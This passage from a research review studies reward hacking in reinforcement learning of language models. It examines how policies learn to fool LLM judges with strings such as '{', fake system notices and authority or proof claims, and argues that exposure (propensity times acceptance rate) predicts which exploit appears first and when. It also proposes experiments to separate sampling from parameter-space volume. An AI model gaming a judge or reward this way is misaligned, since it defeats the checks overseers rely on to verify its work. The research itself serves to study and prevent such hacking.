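Lyu and colleagues ran each pair twice, and the exploit with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. A prediction based only on acceptance rate would have been wrong in all four runs with the first two pairs, and one based only on propensity would have been wrong in both runs with the third pair.

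### Results of the main runs

The policy adopted an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit it adopted had the highest exposure, which is the product of propensity and acceptance rate. That exploit had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity.

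Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separated exploits that the policy took up from those it did not. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit that was taken up ranks above a randomly chosen one that was not (0.5 is chance). Across the 24 runs with the original four judges, it was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for acceptance rate and 0.847 for propensity. Exposure's lead over acceptance rate is narrow partly because most of these comparisons are easy. One judge, xVerify, accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems, so all its exploits are easy to rule out with either measure. The count of 12 against six is more informative because it concerns which of several workable exploits came first.

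The 12 main runs started from only three policies, so they are not fully independent. Each of the six two-exploit runs started from a different policy. Across all nine starting policies, exposure correctly predicted the first exploit for nine, propensity for four and acceptance rate for two. The results also do not show that propensity and acceptance rate matter exactly equally. The first exploit would still have ranked highest in all 12 main runs if the logarithm of propensity had been given anywhere from 0.46 to 1.66 times the weight of the logarithm of acceptance rate.

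Exposure also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited their fine-tuned judge but not the model they built it from. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. Huang and colleagues had measured a much smaller gap because they averaged over many empty-symbol answers instead of testing this one. In hard-problem runs from the same three starting policies, all three policies exploited the fine-tuned judge. Only one exploited the original judge, in the only run against that judge where the highest exposure was above 1.92. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 came first in any main run.

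### The number of rewards before take-off

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. A line fitted to the 12 first exploits gives

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

or about 138 steps for an exposure of 2 and 67 for an exposure of 4. This is close to the inverse relationship that follows from on-policy sampling. Each first exploit had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before its onset. In the six runs with two exploits, exploitation began somewhat earlier than the line predicts, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, but within the range that Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance.

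The relationship also distinguishes two versions of the sampling account. In Liu's formula for natural policy gradient, each strategy grows exponentially at a rate set by its reward, so a rare exploit with a high acceptance rate can catch up quickly. For the first run in the table, the formula predicts that the proof claim would overtake honest answers at about time 7.4 and the authority claim at about 9.5. But the authority claim came first, as expected if an exploit's growth also depends on how often the policy samples it.

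The three control runs used the judge most vulnerable to these strings, and none led to exploitation. The original model's exposure was less than 0.03, and at that level the fitted line predicts that exploitation would begin after at least 11,000 steps, nearly 40 times the length of a run. This prediction is far outside the range of the data, but it suggests that 300 steps without exploitation are weak evidence that it would never happen.

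Rare exploits can become common much sooner in other set-ups. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that hosts model training, describes giving a one-billion-weight model a secret bonus for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Copper" appeared in 0.31% of stories before training and in half of them after 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and reached 47.7% by step 100. (All the starting frequencies are multiples of about 0.16%, so the one for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.) The time a word took to reach half of the stories was not inversely proportional to its starting frequency. "Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" before training but reached that level only about four times as fast.

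Propensity is also a poor guide to onset when the training set-up varies. In some of the 325 coding runs that *SimHack* (Google Research) draws on, a policy with a higher initial exploit rate took longer to reach the point where half its answers were exploits. *SimHack* also found that prompt order, the number of rollouts per prompt and the learning rate all changed the onset, even when the starting policy was the same. This does not contradict Lyu and colleagues' results, because they compared exploits within a run, where these settings are the same.

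### Why there was no exploitation on easy problems

All 12 main runs that showed exploitation used hard problems. On easy problems, exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 did not take hold. The judges accepted exploits equally often on both kinds of problem, so the difference must come from how much an accepted exploit is worth.

In GRPO, that depends on the other answers in the group. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, an accepted answer in a group of eight has an advantage of

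√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

During the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of about 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, a ratio of about 2.6.

That is not enough to explain the result. Dividing an exposure of 9.4 by 2.6 leaves 3.6, and exploits with exposures of that size took off within about 60 steps in the runs with two exploits. The larger effect comes from rejected exploits, which have negative advantages. If the judge accepts an exploit with probability a, then its average advantage is about

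(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

so it gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. For "{" with an acceptance rate of 63%, this average is about +1.03 on hard problems and −0.02 on easy ones. On easy problems, the policy had nothing to gain by replacing honest answers with "{". Most of this effect comes from subtracting the group mean, and dividing by the standard deviation only makes it stronger.

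Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by propensity, and the resulting score raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by ranking exploits on easy problems lower. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of two datasets, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The difference in advantages remained within one of the datasets, but Lyu and colleagues did not train on that dataset separately.

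Easy tasks do not prevent exploitation when the exploit's reward is added to the honest reward. Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of a writing task while secretly rewarding the word "silver". When the model met the stated requirement from the start, the word appeared in half its answers after 47 steps. This took 38 steps when the requirements were practically impossible to meet, and 58 and 77 steps in two versions where the model could gradually improve at the task. A model that already earns the full honest reward can still gain from adding "silver", whereas "{" earns no extra reward once the model has solved the mathematics problem.

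Difficulty can also increase propensity without training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models standard and hard versions of the same tasks, with the same exploits available. Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard versions but used one in 1.2% of cases on the hard versions. Lyu and colleagues measured propensity separately on hard and easy problems, so their exposures already include any such effect.

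### Removing one exploit

To test the predictions, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the hard-problem runs with a rule that rejected one exploit in each. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the exploit with the highest acceptance rate in the audit of the judge, but the exploit that had come first in the original runs still came first.

In the other two runs, they blocked the exploit that had come first. Against the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues' work, the exploit with the next-highest exposure then came first, as predicted. The prediction failed in the other run, where the fake system notice had the highest remaining exposure but the policy never adopted it. The authority claim came first there, although it ranked third.

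The average advantage explains part of this failure. The judge accepted the fake notice 30% of the time and the policy's answers as a whole 26% of the time, so attempts at the notice had an average advantage of only about 0.09, compared with 0.80 for the authority claim. But the score that includes advantage was also wrong, since it ranked the proof claim first. The proof claim and the authority claim had similar exposures, 2.15 and 2.04, so which one was exploited first could easily have been due to chance.

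Blocking the first exploit delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. The policy had other exploits with nearly as much exposure, and the rule did nothing to reduce them.

### Later takeovers

The first exploit does not always last. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the other exploit took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. These later exploits had exposures of 0.89 to 1.46 before training, lower than any first exploit's.

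*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO with equations from the theory of natural selection, in which a behaviour becomes more common when it scores above the current average and rarer when it scores below. The average changes as the policy does. With the second pair in the table, the judge at first accepts about 21% of answers. Both exploits are well above this, and "{" gains more overall because the policy writes it almost four times as often. But once most answers are "{", the average is close to 69%, so "{" has little advantage left. "Thought process:", with an acceptance rate of 86%, is still 17 points above the average and can keep growing.

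A later exploit therefore replaces an earlier one only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still samples it. In all six runs with a later exploit, including two main runs and one with a blocked exploit, the later exploit had the higher acceptance rate. In the first run in the table, the proof claim also had a higher acceptance rate than the authority claim, but the policy had stopped writing it and the authority claim stayed in place. Predicting the final exploit thus also requires knowing which exploits the policy will keep sampling.

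### What this implies for volume

Lyu and colleagues showed that sampling is enough to predict the first exploit in this setting. They did not measure volume, so their results do not show that it is irrelevant.

These results count against the idea that an exploit's total volume determines whether a policy finds it. Each exploit has the same total volume in every run with the same judge and problems. Yet against one judge, the first exploit found varied across the three versions of the policy, depending on which strings had been common in the fine-tuning data.

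Local volume around the starting weights could still have played a part. Fine-tuning on exploit strings changed the weights, and training data can change local volume, as it did in Scherlis and Belrose's poisoned image classifier. In the single-logit model with a noise standard deviation of 5, raising the propensity for "{" from at most 0.011% to 2.46% raises its local volume from at most 3% to 23%. Multiplying local volume by the acceptance rate might therefore have predicted the first exploit about as well as exposure did. The acceptance rate would be needed because the same three policies behaved differently against Huang and colleagues' two judges.

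The free energy formula of Elliott and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the first run in the table. The authority claim took hold after about 15,000 rollouts, even though the proof claim would earn 0.29 more reward per answer. For the formula to favour the authority claim at that point, the proof claim's local learning coefficient would have to be more than 460 higher, a surprisingly large difference between two policies that each write one fixed sentence. Scaling the rewards differently could reduce the required difference, but the formula would still predict that the proof claim eventually takes over, and by then the policy had stopped producing it.

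*SimHack* also makes accurate predictions without using volume. It simulates training by tracking only the probabilities of correct answers, exploits and other answers on each problem. After being fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, it predicted the median onset for a model with four billion weights to within 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5%. However, the simulator must be fitted to training runs to capture how an exploit on one problem affects behaviour on others, which depends on the weights the problems share.

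Exposure also depends on which answers the policy learns as a single behaviour. On hard problems, the policy answered correctly about 17% of the time and the judges usually accepted those answers, so correct answers had a higher exposure than any exploit. They still did not become dominant, because the policy cannot produce them at will. Learning to write "{" on one problem helps the policy earn rewards on the next much more than learning to solve one hard problem does.

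The exploits in this study were also unusually simple. A policy that tries to write "{" is almost certain to succeed, whereas rewriting a test file takes several correct steps. The strings also replaced honest answers, while a good answer could contain the blessing phrases that Wang and colleagues rewarded. All the runs used one small model whose propensities Lyu and colleagues had deliberately raised. A larger policy might find exploits outside the 14 that they tracked, and an audit of known strings would not measure exposure for those.

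## Experiments that could separate volume from sampling

Lyu and colleagues raised exposure by fine-tuning the policy on exploit strings, which may also have changed the volume of each exploit's region around the starting weights. To test whether volume has a separate effect, researchers would have to vary either exposure or volume while holding the other fixed. The experiments below are proposals, except where a named study has already run something similar.

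### Changing exposure without changing the weights

The simplest method is to start every run from the same weights and change only the sampling temperature. If the policy writes "{" in 0.1% of its answers at T = 1, it does so in about 0.5% at T = 1.3. The region of parameter space where "{" is the most likely answer is the same at both temperatures, so if volume determines onset, the exploit should take off at about the same time. In the one-logit model, the higher temperature instead shortens the wait from about 1,013 to 360.

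But a higher temperature also affects honest answers. If it lowers the share of answers that the judge accepts from 40% to 20%, the advantage of an accepted answer in a group of eight rises from about 1.1 to 1.9. The exploit could then spread sooner because each reward has a larger effect on the policy. Raising the temperature only for the first token would largely avoid this, since that is where the policy chooses between "{" and an honest attempt. Researchers would still have to check that the judge accepts the same share of answers in both sets of runs.

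Changing the prompt is another way to change exposure at fixed weights. *Steering RL Training* tried this on a benchmark where a model can replace the test function run_tests(). Models trained with the usual prompt exploited about 79% of the test problems. When the prompt also included an explanation that the function checks test cases and raises an error if one fails, the rate was about 21%. This was a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

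A new prompt can also change the exploit's volume, as the extra sentence did in the two-exploit example. To avoid this, researchers could show the policy a cue only while it generates answers, then update it as if it had answered the plain prompt. The update would need a correction, because the answers no longer come from the policy being trained.

### Setting exposure directly

Researchers could also insert exploit answers into the training batches at a rate they choose. The standard correction for such outside data is importance weighting. If a share m of the rollouts are inserted exploits, and the policy itself writes the exploit with probability p, then each exploit gets the weight

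p / [(1 − m)p + m]

With p = 0.001 and m = 0.01, exploits make up 1.1% of the rollouts and each has a weight of 0.091. The product is 0.001, the same as without insertion, so the correct weight cancels the extra exposure on average. Weighted insertion removes the luck of whether the exploit appears at all. If runs with it still don't adopt an exploit, the obstacle is the exploit's low probability rather than an unlucky set of samples.

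In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe this problem for correct solutions. They put one solution from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, into each group of eight and found that training tended to ignore tokens that were unlikely under the policy. They show that the gradient on a token's logit is limited by the factor p(1 − p). The same limit slows the learning of rare exploits in on-policy training. Their remedy, policy shaping, multiplies the gradient by up to ten for the rarest tokens. With it, they could train Llama-3.1-8B on problems that were too hard for on-policy training. Both methods started from the same weights, so a difference in the volume of good solutions cannot explain the different results.

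Giving every inserted exploit a weight of 1 would equalize exposure better. The updates would no longer follow the true gradient of expected reward, but the distortion would be the same for every exploit. Three insertions per step would provide 300 rewarded examples in 100 steps. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the first exploits collected between 234 and 804 before onset. The policy's own samples add to the number inserted, so the method works best for exploits that the policy rarely writes. With a weight of 1, an exploit in the one-logit model that starts at a probability of 10⁻⁶ needs only about twice as many rewards as one that starts at 10⁻³.

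Multi-step exploits, such as rewriting a test file, are hard to write by hand in the policy's own style. The policy can generate them itself if the prompt contains a hint. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) explains that the denominator of the importance weight must then be the probability of the answer given the hint. If the policy exploits 10% of the time with the hint and 0.1% without it, the correct weight is about 0.01, but leaving the hint out of the denominator makes it 1 at first.

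In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025), using the wrong denominator made training unstable, and even with the right one, ordinary clipping made training diverge after about 50 steps. Yan and colleagues did not clip the solutions they inserted. Deliberately using a weight of 1 carries the same risk of instability, so researchers should keep the insertion rate low and check that honest performance does not collapse.

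### Changing volume without changing the policy

Rescaling a network's layers can change an exploit's local volume without changing its propensity, but it also changes how far each update moves the policy. Suppose the exploit's logit is z = sθ. Doubling s makes the logit move four times as fast under plain gradient descent, or about twice as fast under Adam, which divides out the size of the gradient. The exploit would have a larger local volume and take off sooner, but the larger steps in the logit would cause the earlier takeoff.

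Dividing the learning rate for θ by s² (or by s with Adam) corrects for this, but the logit then follows exactly the same path as before, so the outcome is known without an experiment. At least in this simple model, a volume difference that comes only from rescaling has no effect once the step sizes match.

A looser match would leave something to test. Researchers could rescale some layers, keep a single learning rate for the whole network, and adjust it until an average update changes the outputs by the same KL divergence as before the rescaling. Some layers would then learn more than before and others less, which might favour one exploit over another. But any difference in the exploits found could come from this shift rather than from volume.

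Adding redundant weights is a cleaner method. Suppose researchers add 20 weights, all starting at zero, to two copies of a network. These weights have no effect in the wide copy, but in the narrow copy the exploit stops working if any of them moves further from zero than one standard deviation of the noise used to measure volume. Each weight stays within that distance 68.3% of the time, so the exploit's local volume in the narrow copy is 0.683²⁰, or about 1/2,000, of its volume in the wide copy. Both copies start with the same policy and have the same number of weights.

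This design has a weakness too, because gradient training would leave the extra weights at zero and the two copies would behave identically. Small changes to those weights around zero don't affect the outputs, so the weights receive no gradient there. For volume to have an effect, researchers would have to move the extra weights by adding the same small random changes to them in both copies during training. If they did this from the first step, the changes could make the narrow copy exploit less often, so researchers would also need to insert exploits to keep exposure equal. If they waited until after onset, the experiment would test only whether the exploit lasts.

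### Training on frozen rollouts

In on-policy training, an exploit that becomes more common also appears more often in the data. Researchers can break this loop by generating all the rollouts from the frozen starting policy. In the one-logit model, an exploit with a starting probability of 0.001 then takes about 7,900 time units to reach a probability of one half, instead of 1,013, because it never makes up more than 0.1% of the data. This assumes that the rollouts have no importance weights, which would restore the on-policy rate on average. The rewards and the exploit's volume are the same in both cases, so neither can explain such a delay.

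Volume is also most likely to predict which exploit training finds first when the rollouts are frozen. The theorem of Elliott and colleagues covers rollouts from any sequence of policies, including a single fixed one. They show that gradient descent on their estimate of regret is a form of policy-gradient training on another policy's data. If training found the broader of two exploits first on frozen rollouts but not on-policy, this would be strong evidence that policy-dependent data break the link between volume and reachability.

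But learning from another policy's data can fail for other reasons. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Atari video games. Only the active agent chose the actions for the training data, but both agents learned from the same batches in the same order. The passive agent generally did much worse. They also froze a partly trained agent and trained a copy, with the same starting weights, on data from the frozen agent's play. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

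Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to networks misjudging actions that are rare in the data. Passive agents came closer to the active agent's performance when the active agent acted more randomly. These agents estimated the value of each action instead of using policy gradients, so GRPO may be less affected. Still, if an exploit does not become common in training on frozen rollouts, poor coverage of rare behaviour could be the reason. Generating the rollouts at a higher temperature would improve that coverage.

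Pairing agents could also test the effect of volume. One policy could generate all the rollouts, and the wide and narrow copies described above could both learn from them in the same order. Both copies would then train on exactly the same rewarded exploits, not just the same number on average. The comparison would be most reliable early in training, because the rollouts would become less relevant to the copies as they moved away from the policy that generated the data.

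### Random weight search

Researchers could estimate an exploit's local volume with RandOpt, Gan and Isola's random weight search, by adding noise to the weights of many copies of a model and measuring the share that regularly use the exploit. Greedy decoding ensures that all differences between copies come from their weights, which is the reason Qiu and colleagues give for using it. Gan and Isola ran RandOpt with 2,000 copies of a seven-billion-weight model in 3.2 minutes on 200 chips, or about 11 chip-hours.

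A search with 5,000 copies can miss any exploit whose share is below about 0.06%. The result also depends on which prompts the researchers use. Gan and Isola found that most noisy copies were specialists that improved on some tasks and got worse at others, so a copy that exploits one judge may not exploit another.

Choosing the size of the noise is difficult, because noise that moves the weights as far as GRPO does might hardly change the model's behaviour. One solution is to choose noise that gives the copies' outputs about the same KL divergence from the starting model's as a GRPO run has at onset. Repeating the search with larger and smaller noise would also show whether the ranking of exploits changes.

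The ranking may still reflect only the starting logits. To test this, researchers could leave the weights unchanged and add random numbers to the logits, as Dufour and colleagues did for ordinary tasks. If this ranked the exploits in the same order, the search through the weights would have revealed nothing about volume beyond what was already in the starting probabilities.

### One exploit or several

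In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploits competed within each run. Ten exploits on hard problems had exposures above 1.92 but did not take hold, and in nine of these cases, an exploit with a higher exposure had taken over the run. A policy might well have learned many of these exploits if no other had been available. To measure how reachable each exploit is on its own, researchers could test it in a separate run, with a rule that rejects all the others.

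Such a rule can itself change what the policy learns. Rejected exploits have negative advantages, so training pushes the policy away from them and perhaps from similar behaviour that is still allowed. Discarding those rollouts avoids the penalty, but the policy can still move towards the exploit. When *Steering RL Training* discarded every successful exploit, the policy increasingly wrote its own test function anyway, often alongside correct code, and the final exploit rate was 0.9%. With a penalty, the exploit rate stayed at about zero. Running the same exploit alone under each method would show how much the choice between them matters.

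When several exploits compete, the analysis must account for those that did not take hold. Lyu and colleagues used a survival model that, when one exploit takes hold, records the others as not yet having done so. In this model, multiplying an exploit's exposure by 2.7 raised its rate of taking hold about tenfold, with a 95% interval from 5 to 59. Matching runs with only one exploit each would show how much of this effect comes from competition.

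### A two-by-two design

None of these experiments can separate every pair of factors. Changing the prompt can change both exposure and volume, and rescaling changes both volume and step size. Training on frozen rollouts removes the feedback between policy and data, but it also reduces coverage of what the current policy does. Random weight search cannot separate the effect of density from that of the starting logit. It would help to combine the methods and test high and low exposure at both high and low volume.

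For example, researchers could fine-tune one model to write an exploit 3.9% of the time and another to write it 1.0% of the time. With 256 rollouts per step and a judge that accepts the exploit 80% of the time, the exposures are about 8 and 2 rewarded exploits per step. The researchers would then use the redundant weights to make a wide and a narrow copy of each model. Fine-tuning may affect volume too, but both copies of a model share the same fine-tuning.

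By Lyu and colleagues' fitted line, the exploit should take hold at about step 33 with an exposure of 8 (90% range 18 to 62) and step 138 with an exposure of 2 (74 to 258). These ranges don't overlap. If only volume matters, the wide copies should exploit first at either exposure. A third possibility is that exposure determines when the exploit takes hold but volume matters afterwards.

| Outcome | Only volume matters | Only sampling matters | Sampling first, volume later |
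|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Earlier in wide copies | Earlier with high exposure | Mostly earlier with high exposure |
| Rewards needed after the first one | Fewer in wide copies | The same in wide and narrow copies | Fewer in wide copies |
| Final behaviour | Exploit lasts in wide copies | Exploit lasts if the judge accepts it more often than the alternatives that the policy still samples | Exploit lasts longer in wide copies |

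The results for onset can be summarized in a regression:

log t = a − b · log E − c · log V

Here t is the onset step, E is exposure and V is volume. If only sampling matters, b should be about 1 and c about 0. If c is 0.5, an exploit with four times the volume begins in half as many steps. Lyu and colleagues fitted this line without the volume term.

The constant a depends on the training set-up. For *Steering RL Training*, the fitted line predicts an onset near step 1,280, but the onset came at about step 80 to 100. That benchmark used a different model and task, and a learning rate 70 times as high, so each set-up needs its own constant. Runs without an onset should stay in the analysis, treated as having an onset after the last step, because dropping them would make rare exploits seem to emerge sooner than they do.

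The regression also estimates b and c poorly if exposure and volume are correlated. A correlation of 0.9 between their logarithms makes the variance of each estimate about five times what it would be with no correlation. Assigning equal numbers of runs to all four cells of the design removes the correlation.

Volume may matter later even if c is close to zero. For two exploits with the same starting probability, a longer gradient means both a larger local volume and more progress per reward. Volume could therefore predict how quickly the policy takes up an exploit after the first reward, unless researchers match the step sizes. This effect could be too small to notice in the onset times of exploits whose exposures differ by factors of thousands.

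After onset, noise in the updates and training on other prompts keep moving the weights, and a policy is more likely to leave a narrow region than a wide one. In the gridworld runs of Elliott and colleagues, the estimated local learning coefficient falls slowly at the end, which hints that width matters at this stage. Researchers could therefore repeat the regression with two other outcomes: the number of rewards between the first reward and onset, and whether the policy still uses the exploit at the final step.

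### What to measure before training

Researchers should estimate volume before the runs start and publish the exact inputs they used for the estimate. The training prompts are the obvious choice, but an exploit may also work on other inputs. *Steering RL Training* always called the test function run_tests() during training, then used ten similar names to test whether what the model had learned extended beyond that name.

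These experiments also need a definition of which policies belong to an exploit's region. Scherlis and Belrose define neighbourhoods by either loss or KL divergence, but neither suits exploits. A neighbourhood based on reward would include honest policies that also earn high rewards. One based on KL divergence could exclude a policy that exploits the judge with a different string. It would be better to define the region by the share of prompts on which a policy uses any form of the exploit.

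The method of Scherlis and Belrose gives only a lower bound on volume, so it cannot show which of two exploits has the larger volume. The redundant weights provide a way to check the estimates, because a reliable estimator should give the exploit about 2,000 times as much volume in the wide copy as in the narrow copy.

The local learning coefficient varies a lot between networks. If it varied as much as it did in the middle phase of the gridworld experiment, we would need about 180 networks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14.

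Errors in measuring volume also make sampling look more important than it is. If half of the variation in log V is random error, the regression will estimate c at about half its true value. In the two-by-two design, researchers can avoid this by comparing wide and narrow copies instead of using the measured volumes.

Propensity is easier to measure, but rare exploits require many samples. If an exploit has a propensity of 0.1%, 4,000 answers should contain about four examples, which leaves a relative error of about 50%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100,000 answers, more than an entire run in the study by Lyu and colleagues. When the exploit is a fixed string, researchers can instead add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. In that study, this sum predicted which exploits the policy learned about as well as sampling did (AUROC 0.976 versus 0.974). Averaging the log-probability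 per token gave an AUROC of only 0.543, because it favours short repetitive strings.

Recording predictions in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever measure fits the results. Before their six runs with two exploits, Lyu and colleagues recorded which exploit they expected first and a 90% range for its onset. They trained a starting model only if exposure and the rival predictor disagreed in at least 90% of resamplings of the measurements. One pair of exploits reached only 55% to 66%, and they replaced it before any of these runs finished. A test of volume could use the same rule, training only on pairs for which volume and exposure clearly predict that different exploits will come first.

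### How many runs are needed

Results can differ greatly between seeds. *Steering RL Training* used three seeds for each set-up. Most runs with measures meant to prevent the exploit ended with either almost no exploits or an exploit rate of 40% to 60%. One set-up penalized exploits using a detector that was right 90% of the time. Its three runs had an average exploit rate of 15%, but only one had learned the exploit, so the average described none of them well.

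Three seeds are too few to compare reachability. Even if an exploit appeared in all three runs of one setup and in none of the three runs of another, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.10. If it appeared in one run out of three, the 95% confidence interval for its reachability would run from about 1% to 91%.

Suppose an exploit's reachability is 20% in narrow copies and 60% in wide ones. The number of runs per group needed to detect this difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is

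n = [1.96 · √(2 · 0.4 · 0.6) + 0.84 · √(0.2 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.4)]² / 0.4² ≈ 22.3

or 23 runs. The 0.4 in the first square root is the average of the two reachabilities, and the 0.4 in the denominator is their difference. With Fisher's exact test, it takes about 28. Putting 23 runs in each cell of the two-by-two design requires 92 runs. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 networks per setting to study when the switches occurred, which is about enough to tell 20% from 70%.

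The policy learned an exploit in 12 of the 13 hard-problem runs by Lyu and colleagues where the highest exposure was at least 1.92. The proposed design uses exposures of 2 and 8, so the policy would probably learn an exploit in nearly every run, leaving little room for volume to make a difference. Researchers could avoid this by shortening the runs or lowering the exposures.

The experiments could also compare onset times, which would take far fewer runs. The onsets that Lyu and colleagues measured typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.5. With this much variation, five or six runs per group are enough to detect a doubling of the onset time, but detecting a 25% increase takes about 46 per group.

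These figures are valid only if the runs are independent. Runs from the same fine-tuned model share its propensities and local geometry, so 23 of them show how reachable the exploit is from that model but not whether the result holds for others. Fine-tuning a new model for each matched pair of wide and narrow runs would be better, as long as each new model has the intended exposure. On the *Steering RL Training* benchmark, where a run takes about three hours on four H200 chips, 92 runs would use about 1,100 chip-hours.
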